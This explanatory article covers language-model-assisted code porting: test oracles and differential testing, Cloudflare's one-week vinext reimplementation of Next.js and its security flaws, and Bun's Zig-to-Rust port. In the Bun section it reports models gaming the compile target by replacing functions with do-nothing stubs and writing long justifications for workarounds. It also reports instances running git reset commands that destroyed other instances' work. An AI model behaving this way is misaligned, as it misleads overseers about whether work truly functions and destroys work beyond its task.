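# Porting and translating code with language models: why rewrites such as Cloudflare's Next.js and Bun succeeded, and what they do not show

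## What does it mean to port a program, and how is a port checked?

Porting a program means producing a version of it in another programming language, or for another platform, that behaves the same as the original. Programmers did this by hand for decades, but since early 2026 language models have done much of it. That February, an engineer at the hosting company Cloudflare used a model to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. In May, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, used models to move it from the language Zig to Rust in eleven days. Both projects had a working program to copy and many automated tests to check the copy against. How much the projects prove depends on how well such tests can show that a copy behaves the same as the original.

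### Three kinds of work

The word "rewrite" covers three rather different jobs. A port in the strict sense follows the old source closely, often line by line. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) recalls starting Bun in 2021 by porting an existing transpiler from Go to Zig by hand, line for line. The transpiler turns newer dialects of JavaScript into plain JavaScript. Someone making such a port doesn't need to know why a line is there, only what it does and how to get the same effect in the new language.

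A reimplementation starts from the interface, which is the set of names a program offers to the outside and what each of them must do. For example, Next.js gives website authors a function called `usePathname`, which returns the path of the page a visitor is on. A reimplementation must offer a function with the same name that returns the same answer, but it can compute that answer in any way that works. Cloudflare's version is a reimplementation. Faulkner stresses in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that it is not a wrapper, a thin layer that passes each call on to the original code.

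A migration moves a codebase that people are using, and the migrated version has to keep working for them. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes a small migration, that of DasBlog, a blogging program of roughly 40,000 lines, which began to move from Microsoft's old Web Forms framework to its newer ASP.NET Core in 2017. Old web addresses and readers' RSS feeds had to keep working, and users had to be able to log in with their existing passwords.

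A migration may contain a port. GitHub moved the runtime of its coding assistant, Copilot, from TypeScript to Rust while customers were using it. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues and automatic checks examine before they join the main code). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) counts 135 releases during the work, so the runtime did not switch over all at once.

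### What decides that an answer is right

All three jobs need a specification, a statement of what the program must do. C has a written standard, and Next.js has extensive documentation. Most programs have nothing so complete, so the old program has to serve as the specification. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?*, an essay from March 2026, calls the codebase the most faithful specification a product has, since users and engineers deal with it every day. But an old program specifies its bugs along with its features, and nothing in the source distinguishes them.

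Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give it a formal definition. An oracle D is a partial function from sequences of test activity (do something to the program, observe the response) to true or false. "Partial" means that for some sequences D gives no verdict at all. They compare D with an imaginary ground truth G, which always gives the right verdict:

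- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything D accepts really is right.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that D accepts everything that is right.

Oracles in general cannot be both. A person reading the output is also an oracle, but a slow and expensive one. Checking for crashes is a crude oracle that needs no specification, because a crash is wrong for nearly every program.

A test suite is a collection of automatic checks that each run the program on some input and compare the result with an expected one. In *Differential Testing for Software*, which grew out of testing compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, McKeeman (1998) names three main sources of checks: engineers, who know where the weak points are; customers' complaints; and commercial suites that judge conformance to a shared standard. Anyone who implements the standard can use such a conformance suite. Over the years, a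 suite accumulates checks from past repairs, and McKeeman notes that it can grow longer than the software itself.

The everyday use of a suite is to catch regressions, things that worked in the old version and fail in the new one. Many teams practise continuous integration: a server runs the whole suite on every proposed change, and the team sees a regression before it merges the change. As Barr and colleagues point out, this rests on an assumption that the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing behaviour. If a change only repairs faults, the oracle for version i will do for version i+1. If the change adds features, somebody has to write a further piece of oracle, ΔD, to judge them:

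D(i+1) = D(i) ∪ ΔD

In a pure port, ΔD is empty. People have already decided what the program should do, often over many years, and the port reuses those decisions.

### What a test leaves open

An inherited suite is still a sample of behaviour. This function returns the number of days in February:

```python
def february_days(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return 29
    if year % 100 == 0:
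        return 28
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

Suppose the function's test suite has three tests: 2023 should give 28, 2024 should give 29, and 2000 should give 29. Somebody ports the function but keeps only the last line. All three tests pass, but the port is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

The usual way to look for such gaps is to measure coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A coverage report on the original code would show the gap here, because the three tests never reach `return 28`. The same tests cover 100% of the new code because it has no line for the missing rule.

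Testing every input is practical only for functions with few possible inputs. A function of a single 64-bit integer has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. *Writing Automated Tests*, a chapter of the Rust handbook, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless at showing their absence.

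Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same input and compares their outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand. When the two February functions are run on every year from 1600 to 2400, they disagree six times, each time at the turn of a century. McKeeman says the method uses computer time in place of the human effort of designing and judging tests, and singles out the replacement of old software by a new implementation as a case where identical behaviour matters. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes Google's use of the method on two versions of the same code.

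Testing two programs by comparing their outputs on the same inputs takes some skill. Random characters fed to a C compiler mostly produce an error message from its outermost layer, so McKeeman's team built test programs at seven levels of quality, from strings of characters up to valid programs that resemble real ones. Even the low levels found bugs (one compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`). Two compilers may also disagree and both be right, since the C standard leaves some choices open. When two versions differ, the comparison alone doesn't show which is at fault. A team that treats the old program as the oracle counts every difference as a fault in the new one, even when the bug is in the old one.

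### Tests that survive a change of language

Some test suites can't be used to check a port. For example, one test of the February function might be Python code that imports `february_days` and calls it. Once the program is in Rust, there is no Python function to import. Another test might run the finished program from the command line, ask it for February 1900 and compare the printed text with "28". That test still works after the port because it doesn't depend on the language the program is written in.

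Fortunately, Sumner could use the same tests before and after Bun's move to Rust, because the tests are TypeScript programs and Bun runs TypeScript. For a web framework, the equivalent is a test that opens a page in a browser and checks what appears.

Tests of internal functions run quickly, and a failure shows which function is faulty. A team can translate these tests along with the code. But a model that mistranslates a function may make the same mistake in that function's test, and the test will then pass even though the function is wrong.

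### The loop of edit, compile, test and repair

An agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and act on the results over many steps. According to Faulkner, the engineer at Cloudflare defined each task, the model wrote the code and tests for it, and the test suite ran. If the tests passed, the change was merged, and if they failed, the model received the error output and tried again. The model does not have to be right the first time, as long as the errors come back quickly and are specific.

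In many languages, the compiler finds the first errors. It translates source code into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, such as code with misspelt names, missing arguments, or text where a number belongs. In ordinary code, Rust's compiler also rejects any use of memory that the program has already released, a common cause of crashes in older languages. During a port, the compiler's error list is also a to-do list, and Sumner used it that way.

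A compiler cannot check whether code does what the programmer intended. The Rust handbook gives the example of a function called `add_two`, which would still compile if it added three, because it would still take a number and return a number. Ports are prone to a subtler kind of error, in which a line looks the same in both languages but means something different. Zig runs the code inside an `assert` in every build of a program, while Rust omits the code inside a `debug_assert!` from the release build, which users receive. In the Bun port, one such check contained a step that the program needed. The code compiled and worked in debug builds on developers' machines, but the release build left out that step.

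The loop also pushes models toward whatever the check measures. When Sumner asked for all the components to compile, the models replaced troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. Compilation was the wrong target, and the models stopped doing this only after the instructions changed.

### Why rewrites had a bad name

Long before agents, experienced programmers advised against nearly all of this. The standard text is *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, which the programmer Joel Spolsky published on his site Joel on Software on 6 April 2000. Netscape was then releasing the first public beta of version 6.0 of its browser, almost three years after version 4.0. It had never released a 5.0 because it had decided to rewrite the browser from scratch, which Spolsky thought was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

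Spolsky argues that programmers think old code is a mess because code is harder to read than to write. The ugly lines are usually there to fix bugs. A function that displays a window may run to two pages because one line handles low memory and another handles a user who removes the floppy disk partway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to surface, though the fix might be only two characters long. A company that throws the code away loses these fixes, and it has no reason to expect a better result the second time, since the original team has probably moved on. It also has nothing new to ship for years. Spolsky says Microsoft once tried to rewrite Word too, and that the resulting disaster was limited to its finances because it had never stopped work on the old version. Joel on Software's *Netscape Goes Bonkers* (2000), a follow-up from November, quotes Lou Montulli, one of the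 five programmers of the original Netscape browser, who agreed with Spolsky and gave the rewrite as a major reason for resigning.

Spolsky makes two arguments, one about knowledge and one about time. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agrees with him and summarizes the first as the claim that the old code contains years of debugging that are "recorded nowhere else". If every repair left a test behind, the tests also record that knowledge, and a team can check the new program against them. A line-by-line port is even less likely to lose it, because the port copies the two-character fix whether or not anyone remembers what it was for. A reimplementation has only the tests and the documentation to work from, and of the three jobs it is by far the closest to what Netscape did.

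The argument about time also applies to ports. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a port tends to go. A team estimates nine months, but after nine months it needs six more, because colleagues have been adding features to the old program that the new one needs too. This repeats until management orders a feature freeze, during which nobody may add features. The team finishes after 18 months with luck, and otherwise after more than two years.

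A little arithmetic shows why this is so punishing. Let W be the months of rewriting that the original program needs, and k the months of extra rewriting that each month of new features creates. Without a freeze the project takes

T = W / (1 − k)

months, and if k reaches 1 it never ends. In the newsletter's example W is 9 and k is 6/9, which gives 27 months. Now let the team rewrite ten times as fast while features arrive at the old pace. W falls to 0.9 and k to 1/15, and T comes to a little under one month. Tenfold speed has shortened the project 28-fold, since the target hardly has time to move. A team that also uses agents to add features faster will see less of this gain.

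Sumner estimated that porting Bun to Rust by hand would have taken a small team a year, with no fixes or new features in that time, so nobody would have done it. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise judges that a rewrite of that size was not affordable before agents. GitHub avoided a feature freeze by replacing one component at a time in the main code while the rest of the team kept adding features.

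## How was Next.js rebuilt in a week, and what did the result lack?

Next.js builds on React, a library for assembling web pages from reusable components. React on its own runs mostly in the visitor's browser. Next.js adds server code that matches web addresses to pages, renders the pages before sending them, and stores finished pages for reuse. The hosting company Vercel develops it as open source. Gergely estimates in *The Pulse* that about half of all React developers use Next.js.

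Before a site goes online, a build tool turns its source code into files that servers and browsers can run. Next.js uses Turbopack, which Vercel wrote for it. Most other frameworks use Vite, which isn't tied to any one host. An ordinary server can run the files Next.js produces, but Cloudflare's hosting platform, Workers, needs them in a different format. OpenNext, a project Cloudflare contributes to, converts them. Vercel had not documented Next.js's output format, so a new version could break OpenNext without warning, and Faulkner compares the upkeep to whack-a-mole. The Next.js development server ran only on Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript on servers, so programmers also needed workarounds to try out Cloudflare's databases and other services while writing code for them.

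Cloudflare also had a commercial motive, since it competes with Vercel for hosting customers and wants to host Next.js sites itself. Faulkner's idea was to reimplement the Next.js interface on top of Vite rather than keep adapting the output of Next.js. Cloudflare released the result, vinext, on 24 February 2026.

### The week's work

Faulkner, an engineering manager, first spent a couple of hours with Claude, Anthropic's model, planning what to build, in what order, and how to divide up the code. They worked in OpenCode, an open-source tool that lets a model act as an agent. The first commit, or saved set of changes, dates from 13 February. Next.js has an older and a newer system for matching addresses to pages, and by that evening vinext could render basic pages on the server using its versions of both. By the next afternoon it displayed 10 of the 11 routes (kinds of page) in the App Router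 Playground, Vercel's demonstration site for the newer system. On the third day it was deploying working, interactive sites to Cloudflare's servers. Faulkner spent the rest of the week on edge cases and more tests.

Each cycle of task, code, test and repair covered a small piece, such as the module that contains `usePathname`. A second agent reviewed each change the model proposed, and another agent addressed the review comments. Faulkner also had an agent operate a real browser, because tests of single functions miss faults that appear only when a page runs, such as buttons that do nothing on a page that looks perfect.

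The project took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers bill, or roughly $1.40 a session. That figure excludes Faulkner's time and everything other people had already built. Still, Cloudflare had tried the same job once before and failed, and so had teams at other companies.

Faulkner set the architecture and priorities himself, decided when an approach was a dead end, and reports that he regularly had to correct the model. Some of its proposed changes looked plausible but did not behave as Next.js does. The model's tests could contain the same mistake, so it took someone who knew the real behaviour to notice.

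### How much of vinext was new

Faulkner's announcement describes the framework as rebuilt "from scratch". Sorting vinext by where its parts came from gives a more mixed picture:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Matching addresses to pages, server rendering, caching, and more than 33 modules that stand in for those of Next.js | New code, almost all of it by the model |
| Bundling (packing many source files into a few), development server | Vite |
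| Support for React Server Components, which run only on the server | An existing Vite plugin |
| The component library | React |
| Tests | Some new, some ported from Next.js and OpenNext |

Faulkner acknowledges all this, and says that having to build support for Server Components as well would have been a dealbreaker. The project's README, its front-page description, makes a narrower claim than the announcement. It says that the core "is written from scratch", according to the copy in Best of JS's *vinext* in September 2026.

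Gergely counts about 67,000 lines of code in vinext and 194,000 in the core of Next.js. Vinext is smaller partly because it doesn't support older versions of the interface. Next.js also needs Turbopack, which adds 311,000 lines, while vinext needs no equivalent because it uses Vite.

Some critics gave Vite's developers too much credit for vinext. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* quotes a commenter who did so by citing Faulkner's remark that about 95% of vinext "is pure Vite". Faulkner meant that 95% of the code would work on any host and only the rest is specific to Cloudflare. That 95% includes the new routing and rendering code.

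The model could also draw on existing knowledge of Next.js. Faulkner points out that the interface appears throughout the training data, and saw the model read the Next.js source code to trace a bug. The core was therefore new code written by a model that had read the original.

### What the launch figures measured

According to the announcement, vinext covered 94% of the interface of Next.js 16, which the README defines as "full or partial support". An engineer on the Next.js side who posts as feedthejim objected that the figure came from a 52-item checklist that Cloudflare had written and marked itself (49 of 52 is 94%). On such a list, a module with only a few constants can count as much as all of React Server Components.

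The same critic ran vinext against the Next.js test suite, which has 13,708 cases. It passed 13% in development mode, 20% of the end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole running site, and 10% in production mode. Parallel routes, which show several pages side by side in one layout, illustrate why the two scores can differ so much. Vinext had 15 tests for them, all of which covered server rendering. Next.js has 90, because the hard part is the browser behaviour, such as what each pane should show when the visitor presses the back button. Vinext had none of that behaviour, according to feedthejim.

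Vercel's side had good reason to pick an unflattering measure, and the test suite is too harsh in some ways. A large suite contains many tests of rare options, which most sites never use, and one missing function can fail hundreds of them. Still, the suite is a much more direct test than the checklist of the claim that vinext was a "drop-in replacement", meaning that a site can switch to it without changing anything else.

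Vinext had more than 1,700 unit and integration tests, which check functions individually or in small groups, and 380 tests that run in a browser. That is a lot for a week's work, but it is about 15% of the number in Next.js's suite, and some of the tests did not come from that suite.

The speed figures need similar care. Faulkner compared build times on one application with 33 routes:

| Framework and bundler | Build time | Code sent to the browser, compressed |
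|---|---|---|
| Next.js 16 with Turbopack | 7.38 s | 168.9 KB |
| vinext with Rollup (Vite 7) | 4.64 s | 74.0 KB |
| vinext with Rolldown (Vite 8) | 1.67 s | 72.9 KB |

The advertised 4.4-fold gain is the ratio of the first row to the last. The two vinext rows differ only in the version of Vite and its bundler, and that change alone makes the build 2.8 times faster. The remaining factor is 1.6, and some of that must also come from Vite. So most of the speed-up came from Rolldown, a bundler that other people had written, and is weak evidence about the code the model wrote.

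The download shrank by 57%. According to the README, roughly half of that comes from Rolldown's better removal of unused code, and the other half from Next.js sending more of its own code to the browser, including code for handling errors and fetching pages in advance. Some of that extra code is probably unnecessary, but a framework that hasn't yet implemented the browser side of a feature will also send less code, and the benchmark can't separate the two causes.

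Faulkner says in the announcement that none of these figures measure how fast a finished site responds to visitors. ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*, from July, notes that vinext tended to build faster but Next.js was faster from a cold start.

Faulkner also turned off pre-rendering in Next.js to keep the comparison fair, because vinext lacked it at launch. During the build, Next.js can render pages that are the same for everyone and then serve the finished files. Vinext rendered a page when someone first requested it and stored the result for later visitors. Faulkner calls this a deliberate choice for the launch and concedes that a site with only fixed pages would gain little from vinext.

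He offered instead an experimental feature that looks up which pages people visit and renders only those in advance. In the announcement's example, 184 of 12,847 pages account for 90% of the traffic, and rendering them takes 8.3 seconds. It's a clever way to avoid half-hour builds for big online shops, but it needs Cloudflare's traffic records, so it works only for sites that Cloudflare already serves.

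The announcement also mentioned customers "running it in production". Gergely points out that it explains this only more than a thousand words later, where the customer it names is a team running a beta version of CIO.gov, a US government site. The same passage calls vinext experimental and says it has not been tested with meaningful traffic.

For an ordinary user, switching to vinext could take some work. *Migrating a Next.js blog to vinext (Cloudflare Workers)* (jokull, 2026) lists the hurdles in one such move. The worst was an error from a library that turns text into code while the site is running, which Workers does not allow. The same error would have occurred with any framework on Workers, but a site owner who has read that vinext is a "drop-in replacement" is unlikely to expect it.

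### The security flaws

Vercel's engineers examined vinext as soon as it came out. Guillermo Rauch, the company's chief executive, said they had reported seven vulnerabilities to Cloudflare: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. He called vinext "vibe-coded", a term for software that people have a model write without looking closely at the code.

An outside audit appeared on 27 February, three days after the launch. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) comes from a company that sells AI security testing. One of its researchers described to the company's agent what to look for, went to bed, and had 45 findings in the morning. After discarding false positives and minor issues, the researcher confirmed 24 by hand:

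| Severity | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 4 |
| High | 7 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Low | 3 |
| Informational | 2 |

The researcher warns that the agent often misjudges severity, but vouches for the critical findings. Many of the 24 findings share a root cause, so there are fewer than 24 separate mistakes. The findings also overlap with Vercel's seven, so the two counts shouldn't be added together.

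All four critical flaws could mix up visitors' data. A web server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's data separate. Under some conditions, vinext put this data in one shared place, so a visitor could receive another person's session, the record that keeps someone logged in. The tests didn't catch this because they sent one request at a time.

Another flaw had a similar effect. Vinext stored responses from other services for reuse without separating them by user, so one user's private profile could be sent to the next. Next.js prevents this with a rule that requests carrying login details don't share stored responses. According to Hacktron, the rule grew out of incidents on live sites and appears in neither the documentation nor the test cases, which makes it the kind of knowledge Spolsky warned a rewrite would throw away.

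Another group of flaws let requests bypass login checks. Many Next.js sites put these checks in middleware, code that runs before the page does. In vinext, the middleware and the code that chose the page could interpret the same web address differently, so the login check might not be applied to a protected page. By default, vinext also skipped the middleware for addresses that serve data to programs. Each piece of the address handling was correct by itself, so a test of one piece would pass.

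In at least one case, Next.js had a test for behavior that vinext got wrong, but vinext's developers had missed it. Faulkner, posting as southpolesteve, described the case in *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*. When a middleware file lacks the function it is supposed to provide, Next.js stops with an error, while vinext let every request through unchecked. The developers had chosen tests to port by listing vinext's features and looking for tests of each one. They already had some middleware tests, so nobody opened the file containing this one. Faulkner proposed going through the original suite file by file instead.

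This remedy would find tests that the developers had overlooked. It would not help with the rule about stored answers if, as Hacktron says, Next.js had no test for it. It also would not help with faults that occur only when there are two visitors at the same moment.

Cloudflare started patching within days. Hacktron's researcher never got an acknowledgement of the reports but saw the fixes appear on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The audit doesn't show that a person would have done better. The researcher says that first versions written by people are just as fragile, and that models only produce them faster.

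A reimplementation may also avoid flaws in the original. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (May 2026) covers a batch of newly disclosed vulnerabilities and states that none affected the latest release of vinext.

### From experiment to version 1.0

On 2 March, six days after the code went public, Ecosyste.ms recorded 4,959 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and 61 open issues for the project. Some of the early suspicion was about whether anyone had read the code. InfoQ quotes a developer who reasoned that no human could have gone through it after only a week.

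The May version of vinext's README, which PkgStats reproduces, still attributes the vast majority of the code to AI, but it lists reviewing changes among the things people do and tells readers to use vinext at their own risk. By September, the README stated that humans review every proposed change for behaviour and structure before it is merged, and that the tests remain the main check on quality.

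The first beta of vinext arrived in July, about 20 weeks after the announcement. ITWriting noted that it still did not pre-render pages during the build. In August, Cloudflare's documentation listed the feature as supported. Cloudflare announced version 1.0 on 28 September in *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) and called it production-ready, with broader compatibility and an automated testing pipeline.

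Cloudflare built a working demonstration in one week, but took another seven months to reach a version it was willing to call finished. Gergely's estimate in the spring that AI had made the job at least 100 times faster covers only the first week. The speedup for the whole project would be much smaller, and Gergely did warn that security and reliability would take plenty of extra time.

It is hard to tell how many people use vinext. DepScope's *vinext* showed 3.2 million downloads a week in August, when the project had published 73 versions. But the count includes every automatic installation, and a busy project's servers may reinstall a package hundreds of times a day, so the count doesn't show how many live sites use vinext.

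Coverage is also hard to determine. The September README still gives the launch figure of 94%, which includes partial support. It also repeats the launch-day test counts, so perhaps nobody had updated that part. Even an updated figure would have barely changed, because fixing a feature already ticked on the checklist doesn't affect the score. The list of known gaps is more informative. It includes parts of Next.js's newest caching system and build-time image and font optimization. Some packages containing compiled code also failed in the development server.

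Cloudflare gave inconsistent advice in the last weeks before version 1.0. Its developer documentation recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js on Workers, and OpenNext for existing applications that couldn't move because of a compatibility gap. But the README called OpenNext the safer choice for anyone who needed something mature and well tested.

The README also rules out copying undocumented behaviour as a general aim, which is sensible for a small project because a framework as old as Next.js has many quirks. But the rule that kept users' stored answers separate was also undocumented, so under this policy somebody has to decide, case by case, which quirks protect users.

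Vinext is built on Vite, and in 2026 VoidZero, the company behind Vite and Rolldown, joined Cloudflare. Cloudflare promised to assign engineers to those projects and leave their existing leaders in charge.

### Should a company publish its tests?

Faulkner thanked the Next.js team for a test suite thorough enough to help make vinext possible. Vercel gives Next.js away and earns its money from hosting. It had paid for years of work on tests that a competitor then used to build a substitute, which gave other companies that make money from open-source software reason to be alarmed. A commenter quoted by InfoQ concluded that the better a team documents its work, the easier the work is to clone.

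One response is to keep the tests private. Gergely cites SQLite, a widely used database whose code is public but whose most thorough test suite is a commercial product, an arrangement that predates coding agents. More recently, tldraw, which makes a drawing canvas for websites, announced as a joke that it would move its tests to a closed repository. Gergely had thought the move made plenty of sense, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison's view that a comprehensive test suite is now enough to build a fresh implementation of any open-source library.

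If the tests are private, however, outside contributors can't check their changes properly, and users can't see for themselves how well the program works. The documentation and source code would also still be public, and the model used both for vinext.

On 25 March, a month after vinext appeared, Next.js (2026) described a public interface for adapters, the software that fits a Next.js site to a particular host, and a shared test suite that Vercel also uses for its own adapter. Another host that wants official status for its adapter has to make it open source and pass every test. Cloudflare had been collaborating on the interface since before vinext, so vinext can't have been the only reason Vercel shared it. But the interface lets other hosts support Next.js without reimplementing it, and ITWriting observes that Vercel now has an incentive to keep the platform open so that fewer people look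 at vinext.

Copying the tests raised no great legal difficulty. Next.js has the MIT licence, which allows reuse as long as the copyright notice stays, and vinext's code includes credits for the tests. A dispute in March over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, involved a stricter licence. Chardet was under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, its maintainer, rewrote the library with Claude and released the new version under the MIT licence.

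Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original library, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Programmers who want to avoid a licence's terms traditionally use a "clean room", in which the people writing the new code have never seen the old code. Blanchard, however, had worked on chardet for years. He admitted knowing the old code well but argued that a clean room is meant to ensure the new code isn't a copy, which can be measured directly. The model had started from an empty repository, and a plagiarism detector found very little similarity between the two versions.

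## How was Bun moved from Zig to Rust in eleven days?

Jarred Sumner wanted Bun's Rust code to be so close to the Zig original that anyone who could follow one could follow the other, whereas Blanchard wanted the new chardet to share as little as possible with the old one. Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner's July 2026 account describes the use of his employer's model on his employer's product, as he discloses at the start.

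### Why leave Zig?

A running program takes memory for its data and has to release it afterwards. In Zig, as in C, the programmer writes the code to release it, and three mistakes are common. Forgetting to release memory is a leak, which makes the program's memory use grow over time. Releasing the same memory twice is a double free, and using memory after releasing it is a use-after-free. Either of these last two errors can crash the program or make it vulnerable to attack.

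JavaScript programmers don't face this problem, because a garbage collector releases memory that nothing refers to any more. Bun has to combine garbage collection with manual memory management, with JavaScript objects pointing to hand-managed memory and vice versa. Sumner says hardly any language is designed for this mixture, and he doesn't blame Zig for the results.

The list of fixes in version 1.3.14, the last one in Zig, includes examples of those results. In one case, a JavaScript program could reset a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it, and the reset released memory that the write was using. A test catches this bug only if the reset happens during the write.

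The team already ran its tests with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects bad memory accesses while a program runs. It also fuzzed Bun (fed it large numbers of generated inputs) and had many tests for leaks. These methods find a mistake only after a run triggers it. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs.

Rust also takes over much of the cleaning up. In Zig, code that opens a file might look like this:

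```zig
const file = try open(path);
defer file.close();
```

The `defer` line closes the file when the surrounding block ends. Every place that opens a file needs its own `defer`, and the code still compiles if somebody leaves it out. In Rust, the programmer writes the clean-up code once, in `Drop`, and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of scope.

The alternative was to stay with Zig and impose a strict house style, with special pointer types to track ownership. The team had started on this, but Sumner disliked it because the types were awkward to use and reviewers would still have had to enforce the rules. He decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 could port the whole program. He did not expect it to work. On 9 May, six days in, he still saw a "very high chance this gets thrown out", according to devtake.

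### Rules before code

Sumner ported all of Bun at once, unlike GitHub, which replaced the Copilot runtime one component at a time. He avoided a gradual port because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and in his experience such code tends to stay. He also decided that the Rust should look like a mechanical translation, even where that made it clumsy, and the team could tidy it up later.

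He then spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md`, which was 600 lines long according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Some rules kept Bun's design intact, such as a ban on Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun has its own code for both. Other rules made the port easier to check. A model could rearrange a few lines to satisfy the compiler's memory rules, but it had to leave a note so that anyone comparing the two versions later wouldn't take the change for a mistake.

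Rust's compiler requires information about how long each reference stays valid, which Rust programmers call its lifetime. This was the one part of the specification that nobody could simply copy from the old program, because in Zig the information is spread across the code that uses the data and the memories of the people who wrote it. Sumner had Claude read every field of every data structure, trace how the program used it, and propose a lifetime. Two other Claude instances looked for faults in each proposal, and the outcome went into a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`.

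The two instances were doing adversarial review, in which a separate instance of the model only looks for faults in another's work. Sumner found that a model tended to accept its own code, much as a person who has just written some code wants to see it merged. The reviewers therefore worked in fresh sessions and never wrote code.

Sumner tried the procedure on three files before he committed to 1,448. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it against the Zig and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections.

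### Translating 1,448 files

The full run went wrong after about two minutes. The instances shared one working copy of the code, and one of them ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes, including those from the other instances. Another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back, and then came `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards them. The disk was too small to give every instance its own copy, so Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the Rust compiler, any other slow command, and every git command except committing a specific file.

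He then made four working copies and put 16 instances on each. At their fastest, the 64 instances together produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers checked every line before an instance committed it, but Sumner says "absolutely none of it worked yet".

This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Some of that time was spent waiting because Sumner had forgotten to raise a disk-speed limit on the rented machine, and a single slow search could freeze all 64 instances for minutes.

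### Working through the errors

The Zig version compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Two crates can't depend on each other, but many parts of Bun did. Sumner had rearranged some of the code just before the port, but not enough, so he had Claude work out where the remaining interdependent code belonged and move it there.

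With that done, the compiler could report the remaining errors, about 16,000 of them. For each crate, a script ran the compiler's checker once, sorted the errors by file and saved the list. Instances then worked through the list without rerunning the compiler, because 64 instances running it at once would have brought the machine to a halt. Two reviewers examined the changes to each crate, and another instance applied the corrections. Fixing the errors took from midnight to 11:30 a.m., and the team slept for much of that time.

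At this stage, the models began replacing troublesome functions with stubs and writing suspiciously long comments to explain why a workaround was acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both problems stopped within a few hours. Throughout the port, when he saw bad code, he had Claude change the instructions that had produced it, and the next round of the loop replaced the code.

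The first command run, `bun --version`, only prints a version number, but it crashed immediately. Instances fixed one command after another until Bun's test runner worked, then started on the tests in batches of about 100 files. For each failing test, one instance proposed a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. Some tests use up every network connection on the machine, write gigabytes to disk or start 10,000 processes. Sumner limited each test's memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

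The code then ran on the team's continuous integration servers, where 972 of roughly 4,170 test files failed on the first run. Two days later 23 failed, and a day and a half after that, none failed on Linux. Once the whole suite also passed on macOS and Windows, Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried a number of commands by hand, and merged the port on 14 May, eleven days after he had started. Some early coverage mentions six days and 99.8% of tests passing, but that describes the port before it was finished.

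### How big and how expensive?

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Commits before the merge | 6,778 |
| Tests on Linux | 60,624 |
| Checks run by those tests | 1,386,826 |
| New input to the model | 5.9 billion tokens |
| Input the model had already processed (cached) | 72 billion tokens |
| Output from the model | 690 million tokens |
| Price at Anthropic's public rates | about $165,000 |

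The 1.4 million figure is the number of times checks ran. A check inside a loop is counted each time it runs, so the suite contains fewer than 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted to make the suite pass.

The port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. By July the Rust code had about 780,000 lines, so the model produced nearly 900 tokens of output for each of them. A line of code takes perhaps ten or twenty tokens, so nearly all the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews, repairs and abandoned attempts. A cheaper port would probably have to spend less on checking.

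Sumner's estimate that the port would have taken a year by hand assumes three engineers who knew the code well. The Pragmatic Engineer compares the bill to one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company, and quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who calls it "an incredible deal". Hashimoto adds that Fable works best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success. A large test suite gives a port a very clear measure.

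The $165,000 covers only the use of the model up to the merge. It leaves out Sumner's time, the servers that ran the tests and all the work after the merge. It is also based on list prices, which are higher than what the model's owner pays.

### Two mistakes that looked right

By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. The lost step in the `debug_assert!` is the clearest case. Here are the two versions, with the names shortened:

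```zig
// Zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(source, false) == refresh_index);
```

```rust
// Rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&source, false)? == refresh_index);
```

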